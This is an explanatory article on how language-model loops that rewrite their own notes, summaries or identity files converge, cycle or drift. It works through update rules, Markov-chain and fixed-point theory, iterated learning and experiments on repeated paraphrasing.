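# Convergence and drift in language models that rewrite their own context or memory

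## What is a loop in which a language model rewrites its own context?

A large language model is a program that reads a text and writes a continuation of it. What it writes depends on that text and on its weights, the billions of numbers that were adjusted in training and stay fixed in use. In many current systems, part of the text is the model's own earlier output, such as a draft under revision, a summary of a long conversation, a file of lessons from past jobs, or a description of the model's own character. Each output then changes what the model reads next, which makes the system a loop. Over many passes, the text may settle, repeat in a cycle, drift, or lose some of its content each time. How well an assistant can work for weeks from its own notes depends on which of these happens.

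### Basic terms

Models read and write tokens, small chunks of text that are each about three quarters of an English word (Kaplanski, 2026, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*). At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, so the same text can lead to different outputs on two runs. Greedy decoding means always picking the most likely token, which makes the output nearly repeatable.

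The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it produces an output, including the output itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, distinct from the text used in training. Its size is fixed. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) gives 200,000 tokens as typical and estimates an academic paper at 10,000, so a review of thirty papers does not fit. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced an increase to one million tokens for those two models. A larger window only partly solves the problem, because accuracy and recall fall as the text in it grows.

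The model retains nothing between calls. A chat seems continuous because, as Waites explains, the software stores the conversation and sends the whole history back with every new message. An ordinary chat is therefore already the simplest kind of loop.

An agent is a model with software that lets it act over many steps by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next action. External memory is text that this software keeps outside the context window, in files or a database, and loads back in when a task requires it. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) places external memory between the frozen knowledge in the model's weights and a changing environment.

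### The loop as a formula

Write s(t) for the state at step t, meaning the stored text that the model reads and that its output can change. Write x(t) for anything that arrives from outside, such as a user's message or a test result, and y(t) for what the model writes. An update rule U then produces the next state:

s(t+1) = U(s(t), y(t), x(t))

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) uses almost the same equation, with separate symbols for the environment's feedback and for reward. The rule U can be one line of code that appends new text to a file, or a second call to a model with instructions to tidy or condense the state. With a second call, randomness enters the loop both when the model writes its output and when it rewrites the state.

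Separating the model from U makes it clear that the loop's behaviour depends on both. Kaplanski ran one model, gpt-4o-mini, under several update rules and treats the rule as part of the system's safety design because it determines which text persists.

The formula also implies that the past affects the future only through the current state. Waites saw this while testing compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter summary so that an agent can continue. He set the trigger so low that a single message fired it, and a second model condensed 3,404 tokens to 541. When asked whether it had undergone compaction, the agent answered no and described the summary in its context window as a briefing that the system had supplied at the start. The rewritten state contained the summary but no record that anything had come before it. When Waites added one line of metadata counting the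 compactions, the same model answered correctly.

### Append, replace, edit in place

Most designs update the state by appending new text to the end, replacing the whole state with new text, or editing only selected entries in place.

Consider an invented example, a programming agent with a short notes file. At step 1 it runs the tests for a web shop. The payment tests fail because nobody has started the database, and the agent misreads this as a fault in the tests. At step 2 a user mentions that releases go out from a branch named "stable". At step 3 the test software reports that the payment tests pass with the database running. The file might develop like this:

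| | Append | Replace | Edit in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | Payment tests are broken; skip them. | Payment tests are broken; skip them. | Tests: payment tests broken, skip. Releases: unknown. |
| After step 2 | Payment tests are broken; skip them. Release from "stable". | Skip the payment tests and release from "stable". | Tests: payment tests broken, skip. Releases: from "stable". |
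| After step 3 | Payment tests are broken; skip them. Release from "stable". Payment tests pass once the database runs. | Start the database before running the payment tests. | Tests: start the database first. Releases: from "stable". |

Under append, the mistake is never removed. The correction is two lines below it, and at step 4 the model reads both, with only their order to suggest which is right. Under replace, the damage at step 2 is easy to miss. The rewrite drops the claim that the tests are broken, which somebody could have checked, and keeps only the instruction. Step 3 then removes the mistake, but also the release note. Another sample might have kept that note, since the rule doesn't determine whether it survives. Edit in place gives the best file here, but only because the agent went back to the right entry. If it had put the news under a new heading, "Database", the bad advice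 would have survived word for word.

If step 3 never happens, an agent that skips the payment tests gets no evidence that they work, so its own note prevents it from correcting the mistake. Du warns of this kind of feedback, in which "one bad write can pollute the store" for many steps.

Real systems often offer all three rules. The file commands in Anthropic's *Memory tool* include one that inserts text at a chosen line, one that replaces a passage with another, and one that creates a file. The developer who implements the tool decides whether the create command can overwrite an existing file, and therefore whether the agent can replace its notes wholesale. *Editing as Language* (2026) lets an agent drop, rewrite or append blocks of its working context, each with its own address. The edit instructions do not stay in the context, so the agent later reads the result of its edits but not the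 instructions that produced it.

A model cannot keep appending to its file forever. If every task adds a 500-token note and the model rereads the file each time, then after 200 tasks the file holds 100,000 tokens and the model has read roughly 10 million tokens of notes. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) gives the general result that the file grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the total reading grows in proportion to the square of that number. Designers therefore shorten the file, as in Kaplanski's standard append loop, which keeps only the last 12,000 characters.

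### The main kinds of system

Agents that refine their own work became a research subject in March 2023 with *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, and later designs extended the idea from a single answer to notes kept across many tasks. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. The state consists of the model's own earlier drafts and critiques, and the software appends each new one. The model receives no outside input after the original task.

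*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a verdict on whether an attempt succeeded. When an attempt fails, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the software appends it to a memory that usually holds only the latest one to three reflections. The verdict may come from the environment, from running tests, from a rule of thumb such as "the same action has brought the same response more than three times", or, in some versions, from the model itself.

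Running summaries are used when a conversation or job becomes too long for the context window. A model condenses the older history, often in a separate call that the working agent cannot see, and the summary replaces that history. This applies the replace rule to the older history, with new messages and tool results as the outside signal. Such summaries lose information over many rounds.

Lesson files hold advice for future tasks. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the file contains strategies and code, and a "curator", normally the same model under different instructions, revises it after each question. New questions arrive from outside but the correct answers do not, so the curator must judge whether a solution worked. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o wrote a small search program early on and stored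 it. Its success rate was 99%, against 10% with plain prompting and 19% with the fuller instructions but an empty memory. The 99% result comes from a variant that also retrieves past answers and updates the file before responding. An early success can persist through the loop just as an early mistake can, but this did not happen with every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the sums by hand, and its success rate went from 12% to 14%.

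The curator in that system may rewrite the whole file. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe such a rewrite suddenly discarding most of a file's contents, which they called context collapse. Their alternative keeps lessons as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes the changes, and ordinary code merges them.

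Other systems store unsummarised records of past tasks, called raw episodes, and search them when a new task arrives. Software writes these records, although much of their content is the model's own output. The new task is the outside signal, and it also determines which records the model reads. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) separates the store from the part retrieved, because the whole store carries over from step to step but only the retrieved part can affect the output.

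An identity file describes the agent's character, values and limits, and it becomes part of the loop if the agent may edit it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) includes one named SOUL.md, in the style of the agent software OpenClaw. The file gives the agent curiosity, strong opinions and permission to swear. It also contains an instruction to read and update the agent's files because they are how the agent persists, but the last line forbids changes to SOUL.md itself. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) pairs a file of the same name with a log to which software appends every exchange. In the simulation *MicroVerse* (2026), each agent has a fixed initial profile and a current one, which it may revise only after enough important new memories have accumulated. Events in the simulated world supply the outside signal. *Layered Mutability* (2026) treats the self-description and the accumulated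 memory as separate stores, so that an experimenter can restore one without changing the other.

Text in the context window counts as part of the loop's state only if the model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a programming agent that starts each session by loading files of instructions written by the user and files of notes that Claude writes for itself. Both are text in the window, but only the notes form a loop as long as the user alone edits the instructions.

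### Open and closed loops

In a closed loop, the only text that changes from one round's input to the next is the model's own output. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which a model rephrases a sentence, then rephrases the result, for fifty rounds, with the same instruction each time and no record of earlier versions. The term x(t) drops out, which leaves a(t+1) = F(a(t)), the formula that *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) starts from. The text in later rounds depends only on the starting text, the fixed instruction, the weights and chance. If the text has picked up a false statement, no new information from outside the loop can correct it.

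An open loop also receives outside information. Most working agents are open, but how much outside information they receive varies widely. *Self-Refine* is closed once it has received the task. *Reflexion* is open when a game returns success or failure, but only partly open when the model writes its own unit tests, because the results come from running the code but the model chose what to check.

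Feedback that carries little information may correct very little. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined logs of *Reflexion* agents running on an old model, gpt-3.5-turbo, in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had "frozen" reflections, meaning that at least half of the later ones nearly copied earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections concerned a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment restated the correct task at every restart. If these runs kept *Reflexion*'s usual limit of three reflections in memory, the first false one had dropped out long before the end, and the error persisted because later reflections repeated it.

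Bad notes were not the main reason the agent failed, however. With its memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved only two of the 16 tasks within ten tries. It solved both on the first attempt, while the agent with notes had needed seven and eight attempts. When software extracted the failed actions and the environment's replies from the log and gave them to the model, 86% of reflections named the right object, and the agent solved three tasks. The more specific information improved the notes far more than it improved performance. The later gpt-4o-mini named the right object every time without that help but still solved only two tasks.

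### Changing text and changing weights

"Model collapse", which people sometimes confuse with these loops, concerns repeated training, in which developers train a model on text that an earlier model generated, then use the new model to generate text for training the next. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the classic findings that the rare parts of the original data disappear and that quality or diversity declines unless enough fresh real data comes in. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that the decline follows when each generation's synthetic data replaces the real data, and that keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to it avoids collapse.

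This partly resembles replace and append, but each round of training changes the model's weights, while the loops described here leave them fixed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also distinguishes updating an external store from editing a model's parameters. Anyone can read a notes file and delete a line that is wrong, and deleting all the stored text restores the model's original behavior. A retrained model has no such line to delete, so its developers would have to go back to an earlier copy. A proof or experiment about collapse in training therefore does not establish where a loop with frozen weights will end up.

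## What would it mean for such a loop to converge?

"Convergence" has at least four meanings here, and a loop can converge in one sense but not the others. Suppose an agent rewrites a short note about its project every evening. The note may reach a fixed point, a wording that the next rewrite leaves unchanged. It may enter a cycle, alternating between two wordings. It may reach a stationary distribution, where the note keeps changing but the probability of each wording stays the same from one evening to the next. Or it may be bounded, changing without any such regularity but never getting far from the original.

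| Claim | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | s(t+1) = s(t) | The text may be wrong, or far from where it started |
| Cycle | s(t+k) = s(t) for some fixed k | The text may change at every step |
| Stationary distribution | Each state is as likely at step t+1 as at step t | Any single run may keep changing for ever |
| Bounded | The distance from s(t) to a reference never exceeds a limit | The text may never settle |

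None of these conditions depends on the quality of the note. For example, the loop has reached a fixed point if the agent has deleted the whole note and every rewrite returns an empty file.

A claim of boundedness also needs a measure and a limit. Any system with a maximum file size bounds the length of its text, so showing that length is bounded tells us little. In one of Tacheny's experiments, a loop that rewrote a sentence while preserving its meaning levelled off at a similarity of about 0.75 to the original. On that measure, the text nearly stopped drifting but remained some distance from the original.

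### Exact and approximate fixed points

Researchers often settle for near-equality, because a model told to improve a text may keep making small changes, such as moving commas. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times in a row. All 50 approximately converged, meaning that two successive revisions each changed the abstract by less than 2% in edit distance (roughly, the share of characters inserted, deleted or substituted) and by less than 3% in word count.

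With the default random sampling, 47 of the abstracts came back exactly the same at least once, but only 28 came back unchanged from the tenth revision. The other 19 had reached an apparent fixed point and then left it. In a sampled loop, one unchanged revision shows that the model can return the text as it is, but not that it always will.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so low values concentrate the probability on the leading token, and 0 means greedy decoding. All 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, and 46 did so at the last revision. A deterministic loop cannot leave a fixed point, so the four that changed again suggest that the decoding was not quite deterministic. Jones (2026) describes a possible cause in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous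 language-model feedback*. A graphics processor may round its sums differently depending on which other requests it is handling. Jones gave a model with 7 billion weights 96 addition problems, each once alone and once beside three others, and greedy decoding produced different answers to ten of them.

### Why a deterministic closed loop must repeat

A closed loop with truly greedy decoding and a limit of K tokens on the stored text must eventually enter a cycle. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V + V² + ... + V^K possible non-empty texts. This number is enormous but finite, so a long enough run must visit some text twice. Since the next text depends only on the current one, the run then repeats everything that followed the first visit. A fixed point is a cycle of length one.

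Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, built a toy model with two tokens and a context of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. A greedy run of that model must return to an earlier state by the fifteenth state. For GPT-3, they put the number of possible one-token transitions at about 10^9632, so the limit on how long a run can go without repeating is too large to be useful. Observed cycles are far shorter than this limit. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model rewriting code alternated between a few variants, and paraphrasing loops behave similarly.

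The argument holds only if the state includes everything that affects the next step. If the software puts today's date or a step counter into the prompt, the model can rewrite the same note differently the second time it appears. The argument also depends on the length limit, because an append-only file that grows at every step never returns to an earlier text.

### Sampled loops as Markov chains

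With sampling, the current text determines only the probabilities of the possible next texts. The loop is then a Markov chain, a process in which the past affects the next state only through the present one. If there are finitely many states, a table can hold the probability of moving from each state to every other state.

Suppose the nightly note has only two wordings, A and B, and each rewrite turns A into B with probability 0.1 and B into A with probability 0.3. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) gives the formula for the long-run probability of A in a two-state chain like this one, which is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. If the note starts as A, the probability that it is A on successive nights is 1, 0.9, 0.84, 0.804, and the distance from 0.75 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each night. If it starts as B, the probability of A rises towards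 the same 0.75. Even after this distribution has converged, the note still changes on an average of 15% of nights.

Two conditions guarantee that a finite chain's starting state eventually stops mattering in this way. The chain must be able to get from every state to every other, perhaps in several steps, and it must not cycle through its states in a fixed rhythm. The first condition fails if A never becomes B and B never becomes A, because the wording then stays as it was on the first night. The second fails if each always turns into the other, because the wording on night 100 then still depends on the wording on night 0. When both conditions hold, the share of time that one long run spends in each context also approaches that context's stationary probability, as *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) proves for a simplified language model.

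Zekri and colleagues prove that a language model that writes one token at a time, and drops the oldest token when its window is full, has a unique stationary distribution. Ordinary sampling gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can get from any full window to any other. The same result holds for a loop that replaces its whole state, because it can go from any text within the length limit to any other in a single round. The argument fails for an edit-in-place system with a locked entry, because no sequence of updates can change the locked text.

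Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens before they sample. One common method, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold p and discards the rest. If p is 0.95 and the leading token has a probability of 0.96, that token becomes certain. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) shows that a model can never leave a repeated passage once the cut-off leaves only one candidate at every position. Raising the temperature does not help if the software applies the cut-off before the temperature, since the only remaining candidate has probability 1 at any temperature.

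Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state or set of states that a chain enters but never leaves. If there are several sinks, a run ends in one of them, and the starting text affects which one. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that the end-of-text marker is such a sink in ordinary generation if nothing can follow it. A rewriting loop continues past the marker only because the software starts a new call.

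Even without sinks, convergence may take too long to matter. In the toy model with 14 states, the chain reached its stationary distribution in about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 steps at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps. Zekri and colleagues' general bound on the remaining distance after n steps is (1 − 2ε)^(n/K − 1), with n/K rounded down, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. From any full window, the probabilities of being at each full window K steps later add up to 1, so ε cannot exceed one divided by the number of full windows. A real model has so many possible windows that the bound is useless for any run anyone could carry out.

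An older experiment shows how such a loop can get stuck. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) repeatedly resampled single words in a sentence with BERT, a model that fills in gaps. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that such a chain can reach every sentence if every single-word change has positive probability. But in the 2022 experiment, once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", changing any one of the three words alone was very unlikely. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore restarted the chain from blanks with probability 0.001 on each pass.

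All of this assumes the same table of probabilities at every step. When user messages or test results arrive, the table depends on x(t). In the two-wording example, one user's messages might favour A three to one and the next user's might favour B by as much, so the limit that the probabilities approach would keep changing. The theory still applies if the inputs come from a fixed random process, such as independent draws from an unchanging pool of tasks. In a real project, the tasks change as the work proceeds, so this condition is not guaranteed to hold.

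### The contraction theorem

A stronger theorem would guarantee a single end point. A function f is a contraction if it brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ η |x − y|, with η less than 1

*Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026) uses a standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem. Suppose f maps a closed set into itself and is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some η < 1. Then f has exactly one fixed point in the set, and applying f repeatedly approaches it exponentially fast from any starting point in the set. With η = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the fixed point to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

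Engineers can build this property into some loops. The models in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) repeatedly update a list of internal numbers, and the design scales down the previous state by enough to offset the most that the network can enlarge the difference between two states. Text cannot be scaled down in this way. *XML Prompting as Grammar-Constrained Interaction* (2025) applies Banach's theorem to rounds of prompting, but it assumes that each round is a contraction and does not test this on a model.

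Testing cannot confirm that a procedure is a contraction, because the inequality has to hold for every pair of possible texts, and even a million tests would leave almost all pairs unchecked. It can only refute the claim, by finding a pair that moves apart. Whether a procedure is a contraction also depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of single-character edits between two texts, a contraction must bring texts that differ by one character to less than one edit apart, so their rewrites must be identical. A chain of single-character edits connects any text to any other, so all texts must have the same rewrite, and only a procedure that ignores its input is a contraction under this distance.

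Researchers can instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Distances between embeddings can be smaller than one edit, but "skip the payment tests" may be placed close to "never skip the payment tests", even though those two notes should lead to very different updates. Contraction means that runs from different starts get closer together, so it isn't enough for successive versions of one text to get closer, as they did in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

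It also isn't obvious that anyone should want a memory update to be a contraction on the whole set of possible notes, because every notes file would then end up the same, whatever the agent had learned.

### Noise with and without a pull

A weaker and more useful question is whether anything pulls the state back after a random disturbance. Let x be one number that describes the state, such as a score for how cautious an agent's replies are, measured from its usual level. Each update keeps a fraction a of the current deviation and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1:

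x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

The variance across runs (the square of the standard deviation) follows v(t+1) = a² v(t) + 1. With a = 0.9, it levels off at about 5.3, the solution of v = 0.81v + 1, so the standard deviation levels off at about 2.3. With a = 1, each step adds 1 to the variance, so the standard deviation is the square root of the number of steps. It reaches 10 after 100 steps and keeps growing.

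| Fraction kept, a | Spread after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 20 |

The noise is the same in all three rows. After ten steps, a weak pull (a = 0.99) and no pull (a = 1) look nearly identical, and many experiments on language models last only ten to fifty rounds. Averages can also mislead, because with a = 1 the mean over many runs stays at its starting value while the individual runs spread further and further apart.

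Even the loop with a = 0.9 is not bounded if the noise has no maximum size, because a rare series of large shocks can carry it past any limit. But it has a stationary distribution in which large deviations are very unlikely. Similar recursions can describe accuracy under repeated self-correction, and an equilibrium in a long conversation corresponds to a < 1.

### Bayesian iterated learning

A pull needs something to pull towards. Griffiths and Kalish found an exact answer for one idealised loop, in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's utterances. Every learner begins with the same prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages before hearing anything. After hearing some data, the learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the evidence:

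P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis about the language, d is the data, and the result is the posterior. The learner samples one hypothesis from the posterior, produces new data from it, and passes on only that data.

The probabilities of the hypotheses then converge to the shared prior, whatever the first learner heard, provided the chain can move between all hypotheses. Intuitively, this happens because the first data enter the chain only once, while every learner applies the prior. The central step of the proof shows that another round leaves the prior unchanged. If the current learner's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior P(h), the data it produces have the probabilities P(d) expected under that prior. The next learner samples from the posterior P(h | d), and averaging over the data gives the sum of P(h | d) P(d) over all d, which is P(h). The prior is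 therefore the stationary distribution.

A coin makes the speed visible. Let the hypothesis be the coin's probability of heads, and give each learner a Beta(5,5) prior. That is a bell-shaped spread of probabilities around 0.5, with the same weight as having already seen five heads and five tails. A learner who sees k heads in 10 new flips has an expected value of (5 + k)/20. On average k is ten times the previous learner's value m, so the next expected value is

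(5 + 10m) / 20 = 0.25 + 0.5m

If the first coin lands heads 90% of the time, the expected value goes 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55. Its distance from 0.5 halves every round, as in the noise model with a = 0.5. An individual chain keeps moving around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, the same as the prior's. With 90 flips a round instead of 10, the distance shrinks by only a tenth each round, but the end point is the same.

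The result depends on how learners choose. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed learners who always take the most probable hypothesis. In their two-language example, suppose the prior gives the first language a probability of 60%, the languages agree on half of all cases, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Learners who sample end up with the first language 60% of the time. For learners who take the most probable hypothesis, the formula gives about 95%, and it gives the same result for any prior probability between 50% and 95%. Always choosing the most probable hypothesis can therefore turn a mild bias into a strong one, and the strength of the original bias can't be inferred from the final distribution.

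Applied to a language model, the prior would be the tendencies its weights and fixed instructions give it, and the stored text would be the data. A closed loop would then gradually replace the original information with the model's own tendencies. Experiments with people show a similar effect. In one, described in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016), the first participant saw points scattered around a falling line and redrew them from memory for the next participant. After nine rounds, the points followed a rising line. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), related dynamics also appear in learners that do not use Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce them.

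### Keeping the starting information

Fresh evidence changes the end point. Suppose each learner in the coin example sees 10 flips from the previous learner and 10 flips of the real coin, and gives them equal weight. The expected value then settles at 0.7, halfway between the prior's 0.5 and the true 0.9. In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), every learner got one fresh observation, and accuracy after 20 generations also depended on how much information each learner could pass to the next, but not in proportion to it.

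Chazelle and Wang asked whether a chain could keep its starting hypothesis without any fresh evidence. They proved that it can if the amount of data passed on grows slowly from round to round. For a finite list of n hypotheses, the learner in round t needs

m(t) = (4 / D²) ln(n t / (ε p))

observations, where p is the prior probability of the starting hypothesis, ε is the acceptable risk of ever losing it, and D measures how different its data are from those of its nearest rival. With two hypotheses, p = 0.5, ε = 0.05 and D² = 0.5, this comes to 36 observations in round 1, 72 in round 100 and 109 in round 10,000.

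If the sample size stays constant, every round carries the same small risk of a wrong inference, and over enough rounds the loss becomes certain. The risk falls exponentially as the sample grows. If the sample size grows in proportion to the logarithm of the round number t, the risk in round t falls like 1/t², and the risks over all rounds add up to a finite total that the designer can make as small as desired.

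A continuous quantity needs faster growth, as the coin example shows. If the rounds have 10, 20, 30, 40 flips and so on, the starting value is still eventually lost. If they have 10, 40, 90, 160 and so on, the expected value falls from 0.9 to about 0.61 and stays there. In both cases the record must keep growing, which a notes file of fixed size cannot do. An agent that can store an exact copy of the original can simply reread it instead of inferring it from the latest version.

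### Do language models behave like these learners?

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried the procedure on GPT-4. In one task, the model predicted a man's lifespan from his current age. Software then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction to use in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task at temperature 1. They estimated that the chains converged after 2 rounds for lifespans, 7 or 8 for judgments about causes and effects, and 11 for film revenues.

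They also checked whether the priors recovered for causes and effects could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. Compared with a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely, the recovered priors fitted slightly better on three of four measures and slightly worse on the fourth, which is rather weak support.

In the coin task, GPT-4 was given the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Software then used the prediction to simulate the next 10 flips. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as the model's prior and noted that people show the same pattern.

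Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, gave a different explanation. If the model has no prior about coins and only scales up what it sees, 7 heads in 10 always becomes 70 in 100. The simulated flips still vary, so the count moves up and down until it reaches 0 or 10. Both extremes are sinks, because the model then predicts 0 or 100 heads and the software keeps producing the same result. A chain that starts with 7 heads ends at all heads with probability 0.7, so the average over many chains stays at 7 even though every chain ends at an extreme.

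Starting the chains from different values separates the two explanations, since a sampler of the posterior would reach the same distribution from every start. At temperature 1, gpt-4o-mini failed this test, and its results closely followed the formula for a model that only scales up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same distribution from every start, with both Claude models centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o also passed, but its result is misleading because it avoided predicting zero heads. This removed one of the two sinks, and nearly all its chains ended at the other. On life expectancy, all the models that Cui and Yu tested gave similar distributions from every start.

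These are small tasks on models from 2024, and software rather than the model generated the data for each new round. Still, they show that a model can sample tokens randomly without making random decisions. It may word a note differently every time and still record the same lesson. In that case, the mathematics of learners who choose the most probable hypothesis is the better guide.

### Chaos in continuous feedback

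Jones's main experiments, from October 2026, show how complicated a loop can become when no token is ever selected. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The software then averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them for the next token, and replaces the previous embedding with this average. The procedure involves no random choice, but its states form a continuum, so the argument that a loop with finitely many states must repeat does not apply.

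Jones ran this loop on fifteen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and studied the smallest in the most detail. He varied the temperature and steered the models by adding a fixed list of numbers to their internal state. At some settings the loop settled into repeating text, such as "is it is it". At others it was chaotic: no repeating cycle appeared, and tiny differences between two runs grew until the runs were unrelated. In one closely mapped region for the smallest model, 30% of the settings were chaotic. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in eleven of fourteen models. At the most chaotic settings for models with 7 and 8 billion weights, a difference of one in a million grew to full size within about 15 to 50 steps.

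For one setting of the smallest model, Jones used computer-checked bounds to prove that a cycle of length two and a cycle of length three both exist and both attract nearby states. The same weights, prompt and temperature can therefore lead to either cycle, depending on the starting state. Banach's theorem applies to this loop at high temperatures, but the threshold Jones derived for the smallest model is a temperature of at least 2,700. The chaos in the unsteered models had already ended at a temperature of about 1.9, and people commonly run models at 1.

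In one case, the most likely tokens repeated in an exact seven-token cycle but the underlying probabilities never repeated, so the loop would have seemed periodic to anyone who looked only at the text.

A loop through stored text differs from Jones's loop in two ways. The software has to pick tokens, so a tiny numerical difference disappears unless it changes one of them. The model also reads a whole document, often a growing one, whereas Jones's loop holds the prompt fixed and carries a single embedding forward. Jones states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, and looked for a connection between the two without finding one. On 4,000 multiplication problems, a 7-billion-parameter model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose feedback loop was chaotic, but the gap vanished after adjusting for problem difficulty. Random sampling alone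 can also make two runs of an agent end up far apart when they start from the same notes, so that divergence is not evidence of chaos.

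## Where does a text end up when a model rewrites it many times?

When a model paraphrases a text repeatedly, the wording tends to settle into a few variants within about ten rounds, but the facts can keep changing long after that. Whether the text seems to have settled therefore depends on whether a researcher compares characters, meaning, tone or factual content between rounds.

### Paraphrases that alternate

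Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, with each model reading only the latest version. Each version came to resemble the one two rounds earlier, even though there are many ways to reword a sentence. In one run, GPT-4o-mini called the US Senate's filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9. Round 9 didn't match round 7 exactly, because it kept round 8's change from "a majority" to "a simple majority".

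To measure this, Wang and colleagues defined a 2-periodicity score:

τ = 1 − [d(T3, T1) + d(T4, T2) + ... + d(TM, TM−2)] / (M − 2)

Ti is the text after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If every version equals the one two rounds before it, τ is 1. Six of the models scored between 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5 7B). At 0.60, versions two rounds apart still differ by 40% on average, so some models repeat the cycle only approximately. The average also includes the early rounds, and on longer texts GPT-4o-mini needed about seven rounds before versions two apart were nearly the same.

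A fixed point would also score 1, but in all the models, consecutive versions differed more than versions two rewrites apart, which is the evidence for a cycle.

The models also became more certain of what to write. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each position, so a perplexity of 1 means certainty. The perplexity of each new version given the one before quickly fell to a low level, about 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini on paragraphs. The perplexity of the earlier version given the later one started high, then fell to a similar level. This is plausibly because a person wrote the first text in a way the model would not have, but after several rounds both versions are sentences the model would write.

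Most attempts to break the cycle failed. It continued when the software picked one of four instructions at random each round, and when four different models took turns. Even with the four models taking turns, the other models' paraphrases became more and more predictable to Llama 3 8B, which suggests that the models tend toward some of the same wordings. Raising GPT-4o-mini's temperature to 1.5 made the versions differ more without ending the alternation, and higher temperatures produced nonsense.

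Some of this persistence comes from the procedure. The software generated ten candidates per round and passed on the most probable one, which keeps the loop close to greedy decoding. Passing on a random candidate weakened the cycle while mostly preserving the meaning. A longer instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered it only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

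### Why reversible tasks favour two-step cycles

If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The instruction to paraphrase also requires a change, so the shortest cycle that follows it has two steps, from A to B and back to A. The model could also move from B to a third wording, C, instead of returning to A.

A simplified case shows why a model that keeps paraphrasing a text would eventually return to an earlier wording. In this case, each pair of wordings has a single score for how well either one paraphrases the other, and the model always moves to the wording that scores highest with the current one. After moving from A to B, the model can return to A for the same score, so it moves on to C only if B and C score at least as high together. The scores therefore never fall, and with finitely many wordings they must eventually stop rising. If there are no ties, the model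 then alternates between two wordings that are each other's best paraphrase.

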